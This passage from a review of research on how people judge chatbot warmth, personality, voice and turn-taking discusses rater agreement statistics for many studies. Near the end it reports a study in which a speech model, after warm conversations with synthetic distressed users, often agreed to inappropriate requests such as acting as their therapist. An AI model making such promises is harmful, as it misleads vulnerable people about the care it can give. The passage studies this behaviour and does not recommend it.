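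These conditions favour agreement. The messages are close to caricatures, whereas preference raters usually compare two polished, fairly friendly replies. Deas and McKeown also told their raters to judge how other people would see the messages, which removes some of the differences in personal taste that a developer may want to know about. There were only four raters, all from the same profession. Their high agreement shows that people can agree on relative warmth when the contrast is strong, but it provides little evidence of whether they would agree on subtler contrasts.

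No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the working paper based on the Lend an Ear platform, Kumar and colleagues report that participants reliably identified replies that follow the experts' criteria as more expressive of empathy. This is hard to reconcile with Groh's view that untrained people can't recognise empathic communication, and he is a co-author of both papers.

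Comparisons remove leniency, but they don't help raters notice qualities they would otherwise miss. A rater who mistakes "we all wish things were different" for sympathy may well choose it over a more careful reply that sounds less friendly. If both replies in a pair are dismissive, or both endorse the user's side of a quarrel, the rater will still pick one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

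## Experiments on judging the personality of a chatbot

Psychologists have long studied how well people who have just met can guess each other's personalities. A rater who guesses a chatbot's personality from a few messages has much the same task. Most psychologists use the Big Five, which are five broad traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and warmth) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress, the opposite of emotional stability).

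### What strangers can tell about one another

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder set out four conditions for a judgement of personality to be accurate. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the observer, and the observer must detect it and then use it correctly. An anxious man, for example, may hide his worry in company, so a stranger sees no sign of it. If his hands shake, the stranger may not notice, or may notice and think the cause is coffee.

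Strangers should therefore judge traits that show in ordinary behaviour, such as extraversion, well and inner ones, such as neuroticism, badly. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) examined predictions from Funder's account in three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. As summarised in *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025), observers were most accurate on extraversion and conscientiousness. They had more trouble with emotional stability and agreeableness, particularly if they didn't know the person well. Agreeableness may be hard to judge because rating it is close to saying whether you like the person. Family and friends were the most accurate observers, and coworkers did worse despite seeing the person often.

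The evidence on first impressions alone is mixed. *Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions* cites a 2009 experiment in which only judgements of extraversion were significantly related to people's own scores. The situation matters too. When psychologists filmed fifty people in four situations, strangers judged neuroticism best from the socially stressful one, because it was the only one in which neurotic people looked and sounded more nervous than others.

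A chatbot is rarely in a situation that would make a person nervous, so its neuroticism ought to be hard to judge. Extraversion is easier to judge than other traits, but this advantage may be smaller in text, since strangers partly infer extraversion from a loud voice. Agreeableness could become easier to judge, because people express politeness and sympathy largely in words.

### Texts written to display one trait

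In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) report results that fit these expectations fairly well. They told four language models to answer questions about preferences and outlook while showing a given level of one Big Five trait. Eight annotators judged about 288 of the texts, with three annotators per text, on a scale from −2 (low on the trait) to +2 (high). They also highlighted the words that influenced them. Molchanova and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

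| Trait | Agreement on whether the text shows the trait | Agreement on the level (low, middle, high or can't tell) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Openness | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Extraversion | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Neuroticism came last, as it tends to with people. Extraversion fell from first to second last, and agreeableness rose to first. The gaps are small for a sample of this size, so the exact order may not replicate.

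The figure for neuroticism may be low because the models often failed to express the trait. Molchanova and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the texts, using the annotators' instructions, and it found no sign of neuroticism in nearly half of the texts meant to display some level of it. Most of the models wrote calm texts even when told to be highly neurotic. In Funder's terms, the annotators may have failed because the cue wasn't available. But GPT-4o is a poor judge of neuroticism. Its scores for the trait differed from the annotators' average by 1.77 points on a scale four points wide, compared with 0.44 for openness, so it may have missed signs that people saw.

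All five kappas are high compared with those for preference ratings, but there are good reasons not to expect such high agreement on ordinary assistant replies. Each model had a description of the trait it was supposed to show, and 16% of the linguistic patterns in the texts came straight from the prompts. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes stated its personality outright, and the researchers had to mask or remove these passages. The annotators also had descriptions of the traits. A chatbot helping with a spreadsheet has no such description, and its reply may contain nothing relevant to openness.

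Ordinary replies also vary much less. Suppose that a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the replies themselves differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, because some are written to be rude and others saintly, the reliability of one rater is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.67.$$

If all the replies come from polite assistants and differ with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same rater's reliability falls to

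$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.16.$$

Current models seem to cluster at the polite end. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average questionnaire scores for GPT-5 of 2.11 out of 5 on neuroticism and 4.27 on agreeableness, compared with 3.04 and 3.66 for people. These scores come from the model's answers about itself, so they are only a rough guide to how its replies come across.

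Raters' beliefs about the author matter too. In *PersonaLLM*, an earlier experiment, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave language models personalities to act out and asked people to identify the traits from the models' writing. People identified some traits with up to 80% accuracy, but accuracy was significantly lower when they knew that the author was an AI. The writing contained the same cues either way, so the raters probably used them differently. Perhaps they discounted cheerful sentences that they would have taken at face value from a person.

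### People and chatbots describing themselves

Sophie Körner and her colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz compared judgements of human and AI authors in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. The university's *Chatbots with personality?* describes the design. Seventy people and seven language models filled in personality questionnaires in German and answered open questions about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Each model did this ten times, so there were 70 texts by people and 70 by models. Ten human raters and six chatbots then judged the author's personality from each text and guessed whether the author was human.

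The human raters gave the models' texts higher average scores than the people's texts on every trait examined, especially emotional stability. The models had also described themselves as more emotionally stable, agreeable and conscientious than the human participants did. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that people and chatbots were about equally good at distinguishing authors by traits such as openness and conscientiousness, and equally bad at identifying narcissism, which narcissists are unlikely to reveal when asked to describe themselves.

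These results probably overstate how well raters judge personality. Authors describe themselves in both the text and the questionnaire, so a rater who believes the text will tend to match the questionnaire, even if both descriptions are false. For example, raters would probably score well on a model that calls itself calm and organised in both places, however it behaves when a user shouts at it. The 70 AI texts also came from only seven models, so they vary far less than texts by 70 people would.

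Human raters correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a text 83% of the time, and chatbot raters did so 67% of the time. Half the texts were human-written, so guessing would give 50%, and the figures correspond to kappas of 0.66 and 0.34. The human raters mainly noticed that the AI texts were long and stilted, and they did worse once the researchers matched the texts for length. According to Nautilus, Körner and her colleagues conclude that people treat chatbots as having personalities even when they know they are reading AI text.

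### What would make a judgement correct

Psychologists can check a stranger's impression of a person against the person's own account, the opinions of friends and the person's later behaviour. These sources are all fallible, but they reflect the person's life outside the experiment. Researchers have checked impressions of a chatbot against the personality its designer specified or the model's questionnaire answers, and they could also use the consensus of its users.

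The designer's personality setting is known exactly, but the model may not follow it. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o by combining 100 personality descriptions with five tasks. Each description used five adjectives to make the chatbot extremely high or low on one trait. Each of 500 people then worked with one chatbot on its task and rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire.

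Users easily noticed how agreeable a chatbot was set to be. In job interviews, for example, they gave the agreeable chatbots an average of 4.20 out of 5 and the disagreeable ones 1.57. But extraverted interviewers scored only 3.70, against 3.40 for introverted ones, and in conversations offering social support, the conscientious chatbots scored slightly lower (3.93) than the unconscientious ones (3.97). This is probably because a conversation about someone's troubles gives a chatbot few chances to be disorganised, rather than because users misjudged the chatbots. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch) similarly found that identical personality prompts led to different behaviour in ice-breaking, negotiation, group decisions and empathy tasks.

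Asking a model to fill in a personality questionnaire about itself is easy, and the answers are consistent. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes a framework for testing 18 models this way, which its developers consider scientifically validated. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, the chatbots' scores on three different questionnaires correlated with each other at about 0.85 on average, but they were much less closely related to the personality users perceived.

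| Trait | Correlation between the chatbot's answers and its user's rating | Weakest task | Strongest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.54 (job interview) | 0.60 (travel planning) |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.13 (social support) | 0.49 (travel planning) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | −0.03 (social support) | 0.44 (public service) |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.14 (guided learning) | 0.33 (travel planning) |
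| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.03 (social support) | 0.40 (public service) |

Zou and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a poor measure of a chatbot's personality design. The numbers are slightly less damning than they look, because each chatbot had only one user. One person's rating is noisy, and noise lowers any correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{user}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{questionnaire}}}.$$

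Suppose that one user's rating of extraversion has a reliability of 0.24, like a single rater's score for a written reply in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, and that the questionnaires have a reliability of 0.85. Even a perfect relationship between self-report and typical user perception would then produce a correlation of only 0.45. The observed 0.20 would correspond to a true value of about 0.44, which is still modest but twice as strong. Ratings of agreeableness must be more reliable than this, since a correlation of 0.58 is possible only if a single user's rating has a reliability of at least 0.40. Each chatbot also had instructions about only one trait, so 400 of the 500 had none about extraversion, for example, which would weaken the correlation further.

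Huang and Hadfi followed up this work by replacing the single user with several observers. They gave 100 GPT-4o agents a personality each and had every agent talk to 15 others, which played its relatives, friends and colleagues. The agent and these observers then filled in a 50-item questionnaire about the agent's personality. The agents' own answers correlated with their assigned personalities at 0.93 to 0.97, which is unsurprising because the assigned adjectives were in the prompt when the agents answered. The observers had only the dialogues, and their averaged ratings correlated with the assigned personalities at 0.55 for openness and 0.84 to 0.86 for the other traits.

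An agent called Ethan illustrates the difference. His prompt set agreeableness to the lowest of six levels, and he rated himself 1.7 out of 5. But when a colleague asked for advice on a project, Ethan suggested sticking to the current plan, apologised for not being much help and agreed that checking in with the team sounded reasonable. The observers gave him 3.0. Across all the agents, observers rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the agents rated themselves. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to please users makes it hard for them to be as unpleasant as they are prompted to be.

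The observers' ratings also matched human ratings more closely than the self-reports did on some traits. For agreeableness, the correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for the observers and 0.63 for the self-reports. For openness, it was 0.48 for the observers and −0.25 for the self-reports. The self-reports did marginally better on conscientiousness and extraversion. But only 16 people supplied the human ratings. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.48 runs from about −0.02 to 0.79, so this is weak evidence that the method works.

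Adding observers helped up to about five to seven, after which the gains levelled off. For openness, even 15 observers did not raise the correlation with the assigned personality much above 0.60. GPT-4o played every observer, so all 15 would tend to miss the same things in a conversation. With 15 different people as observers, the gains might have continued for longer.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's questionnaire answers don't reliably predict its behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did. This may be because the questions suit people better than models, since an item about loving large parties means little for a travel assistant. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation by giving 25 models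 300 items written about things that language models actually do. The models' answers still didn't predict their behaviour, which suggests that better wording won't fix the problem. These results are compatible with the Cambridge framework, because a model can answer questionnaires very consistently without its answers reflecting how it behaves elsewhere.

The remaining candidate is the consensus of users, which is a direct measure of perceived personality. If most people who talk to a chatbot find it pedantic, then it comes across as pedantic, whatever its prompt or its questionnaire answers. Consensus is less useful for predicting behaviour. Users might all find a chatbot conscientious because it writes long, tidy answers, but be wrong to expect it to check its sources. Measuring consensus requires many users for each chatbot. Zou and colleagues had only one for each, so their 500 conversations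 can't show whether two users of the same chatbot would have agreed about it.

### A moderate personality and divided tastes

Perceived personality seems to matter to users. In the travel-planning conversations that Zou and colleagues collected, users' ratings of a chatbot's conscientiousness correlated at 0.76 with their ratings of the experience, while the chatbot's own questionnaire answers correlated with the experience ratings at 0.04. Each user gave both ratings, so part of the 0.76 may be a halo effect, since someone who liked the itinerary may have been more inclined to tick "organised".

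*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) avoided this problem by assigning personalities at random. In the study, 150 people had at most ten minutes to plan a day in New York with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot was set low on all five traits for a third of them, medium for a third and high for a third. Neuroticism was reversed, so low meant emotionally unstable. The average ratings were as follows.

| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
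|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (out of 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use such a chatbot (out of 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

The median likeability scores for the low, medium and high chatbots were 4.0, 4.8 and 4.3 out of 5. The medium chatbot scored significantly higher than the low one on all six measures, but its lead over the high one was significant only for intelligence and likeability. The evidence that users prefer the medium chatbot to the high one is therefore weaker than the evidence that they prefer it to the low one. The low chatbot's lower ratings are unsurprising, since "low" meant disagreeable and disorganised as well as reserved. The experiment varied all five traits together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

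Rahman and Desai checked the settings by having GPT-4o answer personality questionnaires, but they never asked participants to rate the chatbot's traits. Such answers only loosely match what users perceive, so participants may not have perceived the medium chatbot as medium.

The participants' comments suggest that they differed a good deal. One called the high chatbot "great", and another found it exhausting, "like a teenage cheerleader". An average hides this kind of split. Suppose 100 people score three chatbots out of 7, and 60 like a reserved style while 40 like an exuberant one.

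| | Reserved | Moderate | Exuberant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 40 people | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The moderate chatbot has the best average score, though all 100 people prefer another one. If the same people compared the chatbots in pairs, the reserved one would beat each of the others by 60 votes to 40. Researchers who collected scores would thus recommend the moderate style, while a reward model trained on the pairwise choices would favour the reserved style. 40 people would still prefer a different chatbot to the reserved one. More raters would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the same average more precise.

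The results of *Vibe Check* fit both a split like this and a general preference for moderation. Ratings varied slightly more at the extremes (for intention to use, the standard deviations were 1.62, 1.35 and 1.58), but each participant used only one chatbot, so we don't know whether someone who found the high one exhausting would have enjoyed the medium one.

Rahman and Desai looked for differences in taste by testing whether people prefer a chatbot like themselves. They measured each participant's Big Five scores $P_i$ and compared them with the chatbot's settings $C_i$ (1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high):

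$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(P_i - C_i)^2}}{\sqrt{80}}.$$

The divisor is the largest possible distance, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Similarity correlated with all six measures, with coefficients from 0.23 to 0.30. But the score depends heavily on which chatbot a person got. A participant with the sample's average traits would score 0.34 with the low chatbot, 0.80 with the medium one and 0.62 with the high one. People who used the medium chatbot therefore had high similarity scores and also gave high ratings, and this alone would produce a correlation. Once Rahman and Desai controlled for the chatbot's setting, similarity made a barely significant contribution to trust (p = 0.049) and none to the other measures they report. They argue that a larger sample might reveal an effect, which is possible, but the experiment gives little reason to match chatbots to their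 users.

Letting each person try several chatbots is a better test than giving them only one. In the last experiment of *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, each participant talked to a chatbot that mirrored their personality and another with the opposite profile. The paper concludes that people affiliate with a chatbot that resembles them. However, most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable (the average in *Vibe Check* was 4.02 out of 5), so the opposite profile is usually a disagreeable chatbot, which few people would like whatever their own personality. Another experiment in the series avoids this problem by varying only extraversion. Rahman and Desai's review reports conflicting earlier findings on similarity. In some experiments users preferred a personality that complemented their own, and in others matching made no difference.

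People may differ in how dominant they like a chatbot to be. Rahman and Desai cite work by Gnewuch and colleagues, who found that users disclosed more about themselves when a chatbot's dominance matched their own. Big Five questionnaires measure dominance imprecisely. The short form that users completed for Zou and colleagues has three items per trait, and "is dominant, acts as a leader" counts towards extraversion alongside an item about being quiet. A quiet, bossy chatbot and a talkative, deferential one could therefore get the same extraversion score. The lecturing reply about the rent would be rated moderately extraverted and rather disagreeable, and the ratings would not show that it talked down to the user. Researchers who want to study status would do better to ask users directly whether the chatbot seemed to place itself above them, at their level or below.

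## Studies of pacing, voice and whole conversations

"Easy mistake to make" reassures a person who underpaid their rent when it is spoken kindly, but stings when it follows a sigh. A transcript contains the same words in both cases. It leaves out intonation, speed and pauses, and it usually doesn't show when the speakers talk at once or interrupt each other.

Comparing single replies also leaves out how a conversation develops. The gentle reply about the rent, for example, is only good if the chatbot helps with the note afterwards. A phrase can also be pleasant once and grating the sixth time, which a rater who sees only one exchange can't notice.

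### The same words, read or heard

Broukhim and colleagues isolated the effect of the voice by having some people read replies and others listen to the same ones. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two replies by language models, and had speech software read the replies aloud in one neutral female voice. After attention checks they kept 94 raters. Each rater received 20 pairs, all as text or all as audio, scored each reply from 1 to 100, and then picked a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play every reply to the end. Both groups read the earlier part of the conversation as text.

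| | Replies heard | Replies read |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater (ICC) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine raters | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Average gap between the two scores when a rater picked a winner | 27.9 points | 41.7 points |
| Average time per pair | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |

Listeners look slightly more consistent than readers, but the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09 for a single rater). The two groups did differ in which replies they preferred. Each group's average scores favoured the same reply in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what would be expected by chance.

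Two panels would not agree perfectly even if hearing made no difference, because every average contains some noise. With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.74, the averages of two panels with identical tastes should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.74} \approx 0.77$. If the same correlation held for the difference between the two replies in a pair, and the differences were roughly normally distributed, the panels should pick the same winner in

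$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.77)}{\pi} \approx 78\%$$

of pairs. That is probably too generous a benchmark. The reliabilities cover differences between all 200 replies, and two answers to the same question may be much closer in quality than answers to different questions. Where a language model rated the two replies about equally, a single person's scores matched their own panel's winner only around half the time. So noise accounts for some of the disagreement, but apparently not all of it. A statistical model that allowed for differences between raters still found that hearing the replies shifted preferences by different amounts on different prompts, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. There was no overall shift in one direction.

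The reversals were concentrated in 40 prompts that make sense only with the previous turn. Listeners and readers favoured different replies in 68% of these, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Noise alone would produce a disagreement rate of at most 50%, and at that rate a split as lopsided as 27 out of 40 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that hearing a reply can reverse a preference when context matters. Listeners had to remember the earlier conversation, which they had read, while a voice spoke, so they may have lost track of it.

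Longer replies scored higher with both readers and listeners, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers (p = 0.045). Readers can see at a glance that a reply is long and looks thorough, while listeners have to hear it all. When raters explained their choices, readers more often wrote "detail" and "response", and listeners more often wrote "user" and "help". Both groups tended to score the second reply slightly higher than the first. Alternating the order cancels this out in the averages, but not in individual choices.

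Listeners also picked a winner on smaller score differences, with a median gap of 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. If a developer converted scores into choices and treated any gap under 25 points as a tie, this rule would keep most of the readers' preferences but discard more than half of the listeners'.

One flat voice might make all replies sound alike, so Broukhim and colleagues repeated 30 of the prompts with three other voices. The average gap was 36.7 points with the most expressive voice, compared with 29.3 with the original voice and 41.4 for text on the same prompts. The other two voices produced gaps of 28.1 and 26.1. But the expressive voice also spoke faster (200 words a minute instead of 158) and came from different software. Only 16 people rated it, and its difference from the original voice was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

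In another follow-up, people heard the earlier conversation as well as the replies, which is the closest the study came to judging a whole conversation. Single-rater reliability was 0.03 when one voice read both parts and 0.07 when each speaker had their own voice. In the one-voice version, 10 of the 22 raters gave nearly everything the same score, perhaps out of boredom. But reliability on these 30 prompts was only slightly higher among readers, at 0.085, so there may have been little in the replies to agree about.

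On average, outside readers scored the replies almost the same as the PRISM users who had the original conversations (0.4 points higher), while listeners scored them 7.3 points higher than the users did. GPT-4o scored them 10.3 points higher than the users did for text and 17.6 points higher for audio. The similar averages don't show that readers and users agreed about individual replies. If a user scored two replies 40 and 80 and a reader scored them 80 and 40, their averages would be identical.

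None of this tests conversational timing. Language models wrote the replies for people to read, and the replies were then converted to speech at a pace set by software. The chatbot could not pause at the wrong moment or talk over anyone, and the listener could not interrupt. The results apply more to developers' common practice of converting text datasets into speech than to live voice conversation.

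### A line in its context

Whether a line sounds right depends on what came before it. *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) reports two tests of this by Sesame, a company developing voice companions. Listeners heard pairs of clips, one generated by Sesame's model and one recorded by a person, and rated their preference on a seven-point scale. In the first test, they heard the clips alone, judged which felt more like human speech, and had no clear preference. In the second, they also got the preceding 90 seconds of conversation, judged which clip was the more appropriate continuation, and consistently favoured the human recording.

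It makes sense that context would matter this much, since a cheerful delivery can sound human in isolation and be badly wrong after a sad story. But Sesame also changed the question between the tests, from what sounds human to what fits. Listeners might have heard some of the difference without the extra 90 seconds if the company had asked them about expressiveness. Asking both questions in both tests would have separated the effect of the context from the effect of the question.

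Eighty people each rated about 15 examples. Sesame doesn't report how much they agreed, so the even result in the first test could come from listeners with firm but opposite preferences.

### Who speaks when

Full-duplex speech models listen and talk at the same time, so they can interrupt, overlap with the user, or produce backchannels (such as "mm-hm" while the user carries on). Researchers often score this behaviour automatically. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, a benchmark that plays speech to a model and records how often the model takes the turn. A higher rate is better when the user has finished or has interrupted, but worse when the user has only paused for thought. The benchmark also measures the delay before a reply and compares the timing of the model's backchannels with people's.

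These measures depend heavily on definitions, although they look objective. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) scored the same recordings of Moshi, a full-duplex model, in two ways. Under its own rules, Moshi took the turn smoothly 42.3% of the time, with an average delay of 2.1 seconds. Under rules modelled on Full-Duplex-Bench, the figures were 95.0% and 0.000 seconds. The second set counts a reply that starts before the user has finished as having no delay. An average of exactly zero means that practically every timed reply started before or just as the user finished, so a model that talks over people could get a nearly perfect score. *TurnBench* (2026) criticises benchmarks more broadly for each defining backchannels, fillers and interruptions in its own way.

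Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *TurnNat*, replace the separate measures with a single score for how typical the timing is. They trained a model on 250 hours of human conversation to predict which of the two speakers will be talking over the next two seconds. The model divides those two seconds into four intervals, and each speaker is either talking or silent in each, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns. The surprise at moment $t$ is

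$$\ell_t = -\log p_t(\text{the pattern that occurred}).$$

A pattern with a predicted probability of 20% has a surprise of 1.6, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The researchers average the surprise over the two seconds before each utterance starts or ends, and combine these averages into a score for the conversation:

$$\text{naturalness} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{mean of all the averages} + \text{mean of the highest quarter}\big).$$

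For example, suppose a conversation has eight such averages. Seven are 2, and the eighth, at a rude interruption, is 6. The overall mean is 2.5 and the mean of the highest two is 4, so the score is −3.25. Without the interruption it would be −2. Including the mean of the highest two gives a single bad moment more weight than it would have in the overall mean alone.

The drawback is that unusual timing is not always bad. A long silence after someone mentions a death in the family may be rare but considerate.

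To test the score, Zhang and colleagues altered recordings of human conversations. Many human replies begin between 0.2 seconds before the other person stops and 0.4 seconds after. They made some replies 1.2 to 2 seconds late and others up to 2.5 seconds early. In other clips they removed a reply, inserted one where the speaker should have carried on, or added too many backchannels. Three native English speakers compared each of 150 altered clips with the original and chose the more natural one. The study uses these votes to check that the alterations sound unnatural. It reports the share of votes and of majority verdicts for the original, not a reliability coefficient. Faults this large should be easy to agree on, like the caricatures of warm and cold messages in Deas and McKeown's experiment, and raters are more likely to disagree about a delay of half a second.

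Researchers have trouble isolating live timing from other qualities when they ask listeners about it. In *DiffuPlex* (2026), crowdworkers scored speech quality separately, but one other score covered interruption timing, turn-taking, flow and the appropriateness of the response. Raters in *DuplexGen* (2026) had stricter instructions to judge only turn-taking, ignore content and voice quality, and consider whether the behaviour suited the AI's role.

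It is doubtful whether people can follow such instructions. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners rated content and sound on separate sliders, yet when a listener rated the sound one standard deviation higher, they also tended to rate the content about 8 points higher. A poor voice could easily lower a rating of timing in the same way.

Reliability figures for timing are scarce, and the best available one measures agreement between an LLM judge and people rather than among people. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) had an automated examiner hold spoken conversations with three speech models on tasks such as booking a table. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the models from transcripts that showed when each speaker talked. The researchers also collected human scores for 120 sessions. Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the people was 0.61 for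 turn-taking.

Lin and colleagues attribute the moderate figure of 0.61 to the subjectivity of timing, even among human raters. But they don't report how far the human raters agreed with one another, so the judge could be about as good as any judge can be or well short of that. Their explanation also fits poorly with another result. The judge agreed slightly less with people (0.59) on whether a model had handled a correction, such as a customer changing a cold coffee to a hot one, which ought to be less subjective than timing.

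The judge's scores for turn-taking usually fell as a session went on, which single-reply comparisons would not reveal. But the examiner was itself a speech model, so no human user could report whether the conversation had become more awkward.

### Participants and onlookers

Two earlier studies had both participants and outside observers judge the same conversations. *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) used Hazumi, a collection of Japanese conversations between members of the public and an animated character. A hidden operator chose what the character said. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered topics such as films and travel. Five outside annotators later watched each video.

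For 60 of the conversations, the participant and the annotators each rated how much the participant enjoyed each exchange. The correlation between the participant's ratings and the annotators' average rating had a mean of 0.43 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants. In a larger group of 155, participants and annotators also answered 18 questions about the conversation as a whole. Some of the correlations were as follows.

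| Description of the conversation | Correlation between participant and annotators' average |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfying | 0.38 |
| Boring | 0.32 |
| Uncomfortably paced | 0.23 |
| Cold | 0.19 |
| Slow | 0.17 |
| Friendly | 0.13 |
| Cooperative | 0.07 |
| Average of all 18 answers | 0.34 |

Annotators were better at telling whether a conversation was satisfying than whether it felt slow, cold or friendly. The last two single-question correlations in the table are too small to be statistically significant.

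The annotators agreed with one another. For the combined questionnaire, Cronbach's alpha, which here roughly measures the reliability of a five-rater average, was between 0.81 and 0.88. Noise therefore explains little of the gap between onlookers and participants. If the annotators' average has a reliability of 0.85 and the participant's questionnaire 0.9, correcting for noise raises a correlation of 0.34 to only about 0.39.

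Komatani and colleagues suggest that outside annotators judge a conversation by a simple impression of whether it went well. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the annotators' answers and 48% of the variation in the participants'. Part of this difference arises because the annotators' answers were averaged over five people, which reduces the effect of individual quirks.

They also point out that software predicts annotators' ratings of enjoyment better than participants' own. This is understandable, since both the software and the annotators rely on what is visible and audible. A developer who tested such software only against annotators' ratings would overestimate how well it detects what users feel.

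Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared four groups of raters on 30-turn text conversations with chatbots from 2020 and 2021. Students rated their own conversations, and three outside groups rated the same conversations: other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the eight questions.

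| Question | Crowdworkers with each other | Crowdworkers with participants | Developers with each other | Developers with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds well to the user's emotions | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Is engaging | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Moves the conversation along | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Overall quality | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

Crowdworkers agreed with the participants almost as well as they agreed with each other, so taking part seems to have added little to the ordinary disagreement between people. The developers shared a standard that the participants did not, which they may have acquired from working on the same chatbot project. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three developers, and their agreement with each other was measured on only 25 conversations. But Kumar's experts differed from the support seekers in much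 the same way.

The groups agreed little on individual conversations but reached similar conclusions about the chatbots overall. When Finch and colleagues averaged the ratings for each chatbot and compared the gaps between chatbots, the groups other than the developers rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Onlookers may therefore be good enough for deciding which of two chatbots people like better overall, but they are less suited to providing data for training a reward model, because they often disagreed with participants about individual conversations. The results also complicate the case for using comparisons instead of scores, because conclusions based on choices between two conversations varied more between groups than conclusions based on ratings.

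In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues found that more agreeable users gave an experimental Amazon chatbot higher ratings. Agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variation, so these traits distorted the ratings only slightly. A bigger concern is that only 307 of the 760 users left a rating.

### When the judge reads only the text

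Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, used a GPT-4o judge that read only the words, whereas Lin's judge was also told when each person had spoken. They measured the sound separately to see what the judge had missed. They ran 38 scripted conversations with OpenAI's gpt-realtime, once with spoken replies and once with written ones. In each script, a synthetic voice plays a user with a problem such as depression or bereavement, who confides more over six turns. In the seventh, the user asks for something the chatbot should not promise, such as being their therapist or checking in on them every day.

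The judge found that the model accepted in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the written ones, a difference of two scripts. The judge also scored the wording as increasingly warm over the seven turns. By these scores, the spoken and written versions were much the same.

In the seventh turn, when the user asked for a commitment, the model's spoken replies were on average 4.5 seconds shorter and 0.4 words per second faster than in the first three turns, and its voice was 4.7 hertz lower and 1.5 decibels quieter. A judge that reads only the transcripts cannot score this change in delivery.

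Kim and colleagues treat all of these changes as moves away from warmth, which is questionable because a low, quiet voice can sound intimate and a reply may be brief because the question was simple. Two people rated the warmth of the voice in 30 clips, but a single listener's reliability was only 0.13, which implies about 0.23 for the average of the two. Their ratings correlated with the text judge's warmth scores at 0.50, but the clips came from the conversations with the highest and lowest warmth scores, and using only extremes inflates a correlation.

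The listeners' notes also conflict with the acoustic measurements. The listeners heard warmth in particular phrases and in later turns, whereas the researchers' acoustic index of warmth fell in the seventh turn. The study therefore shows that the voice changed and that the text judge did not detect it, but not that the voice sounded colder. More listeners might settle that question. The researchers could not ask the distressed user, who was synthetic too.

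## What large preference datasets reward in tone and style

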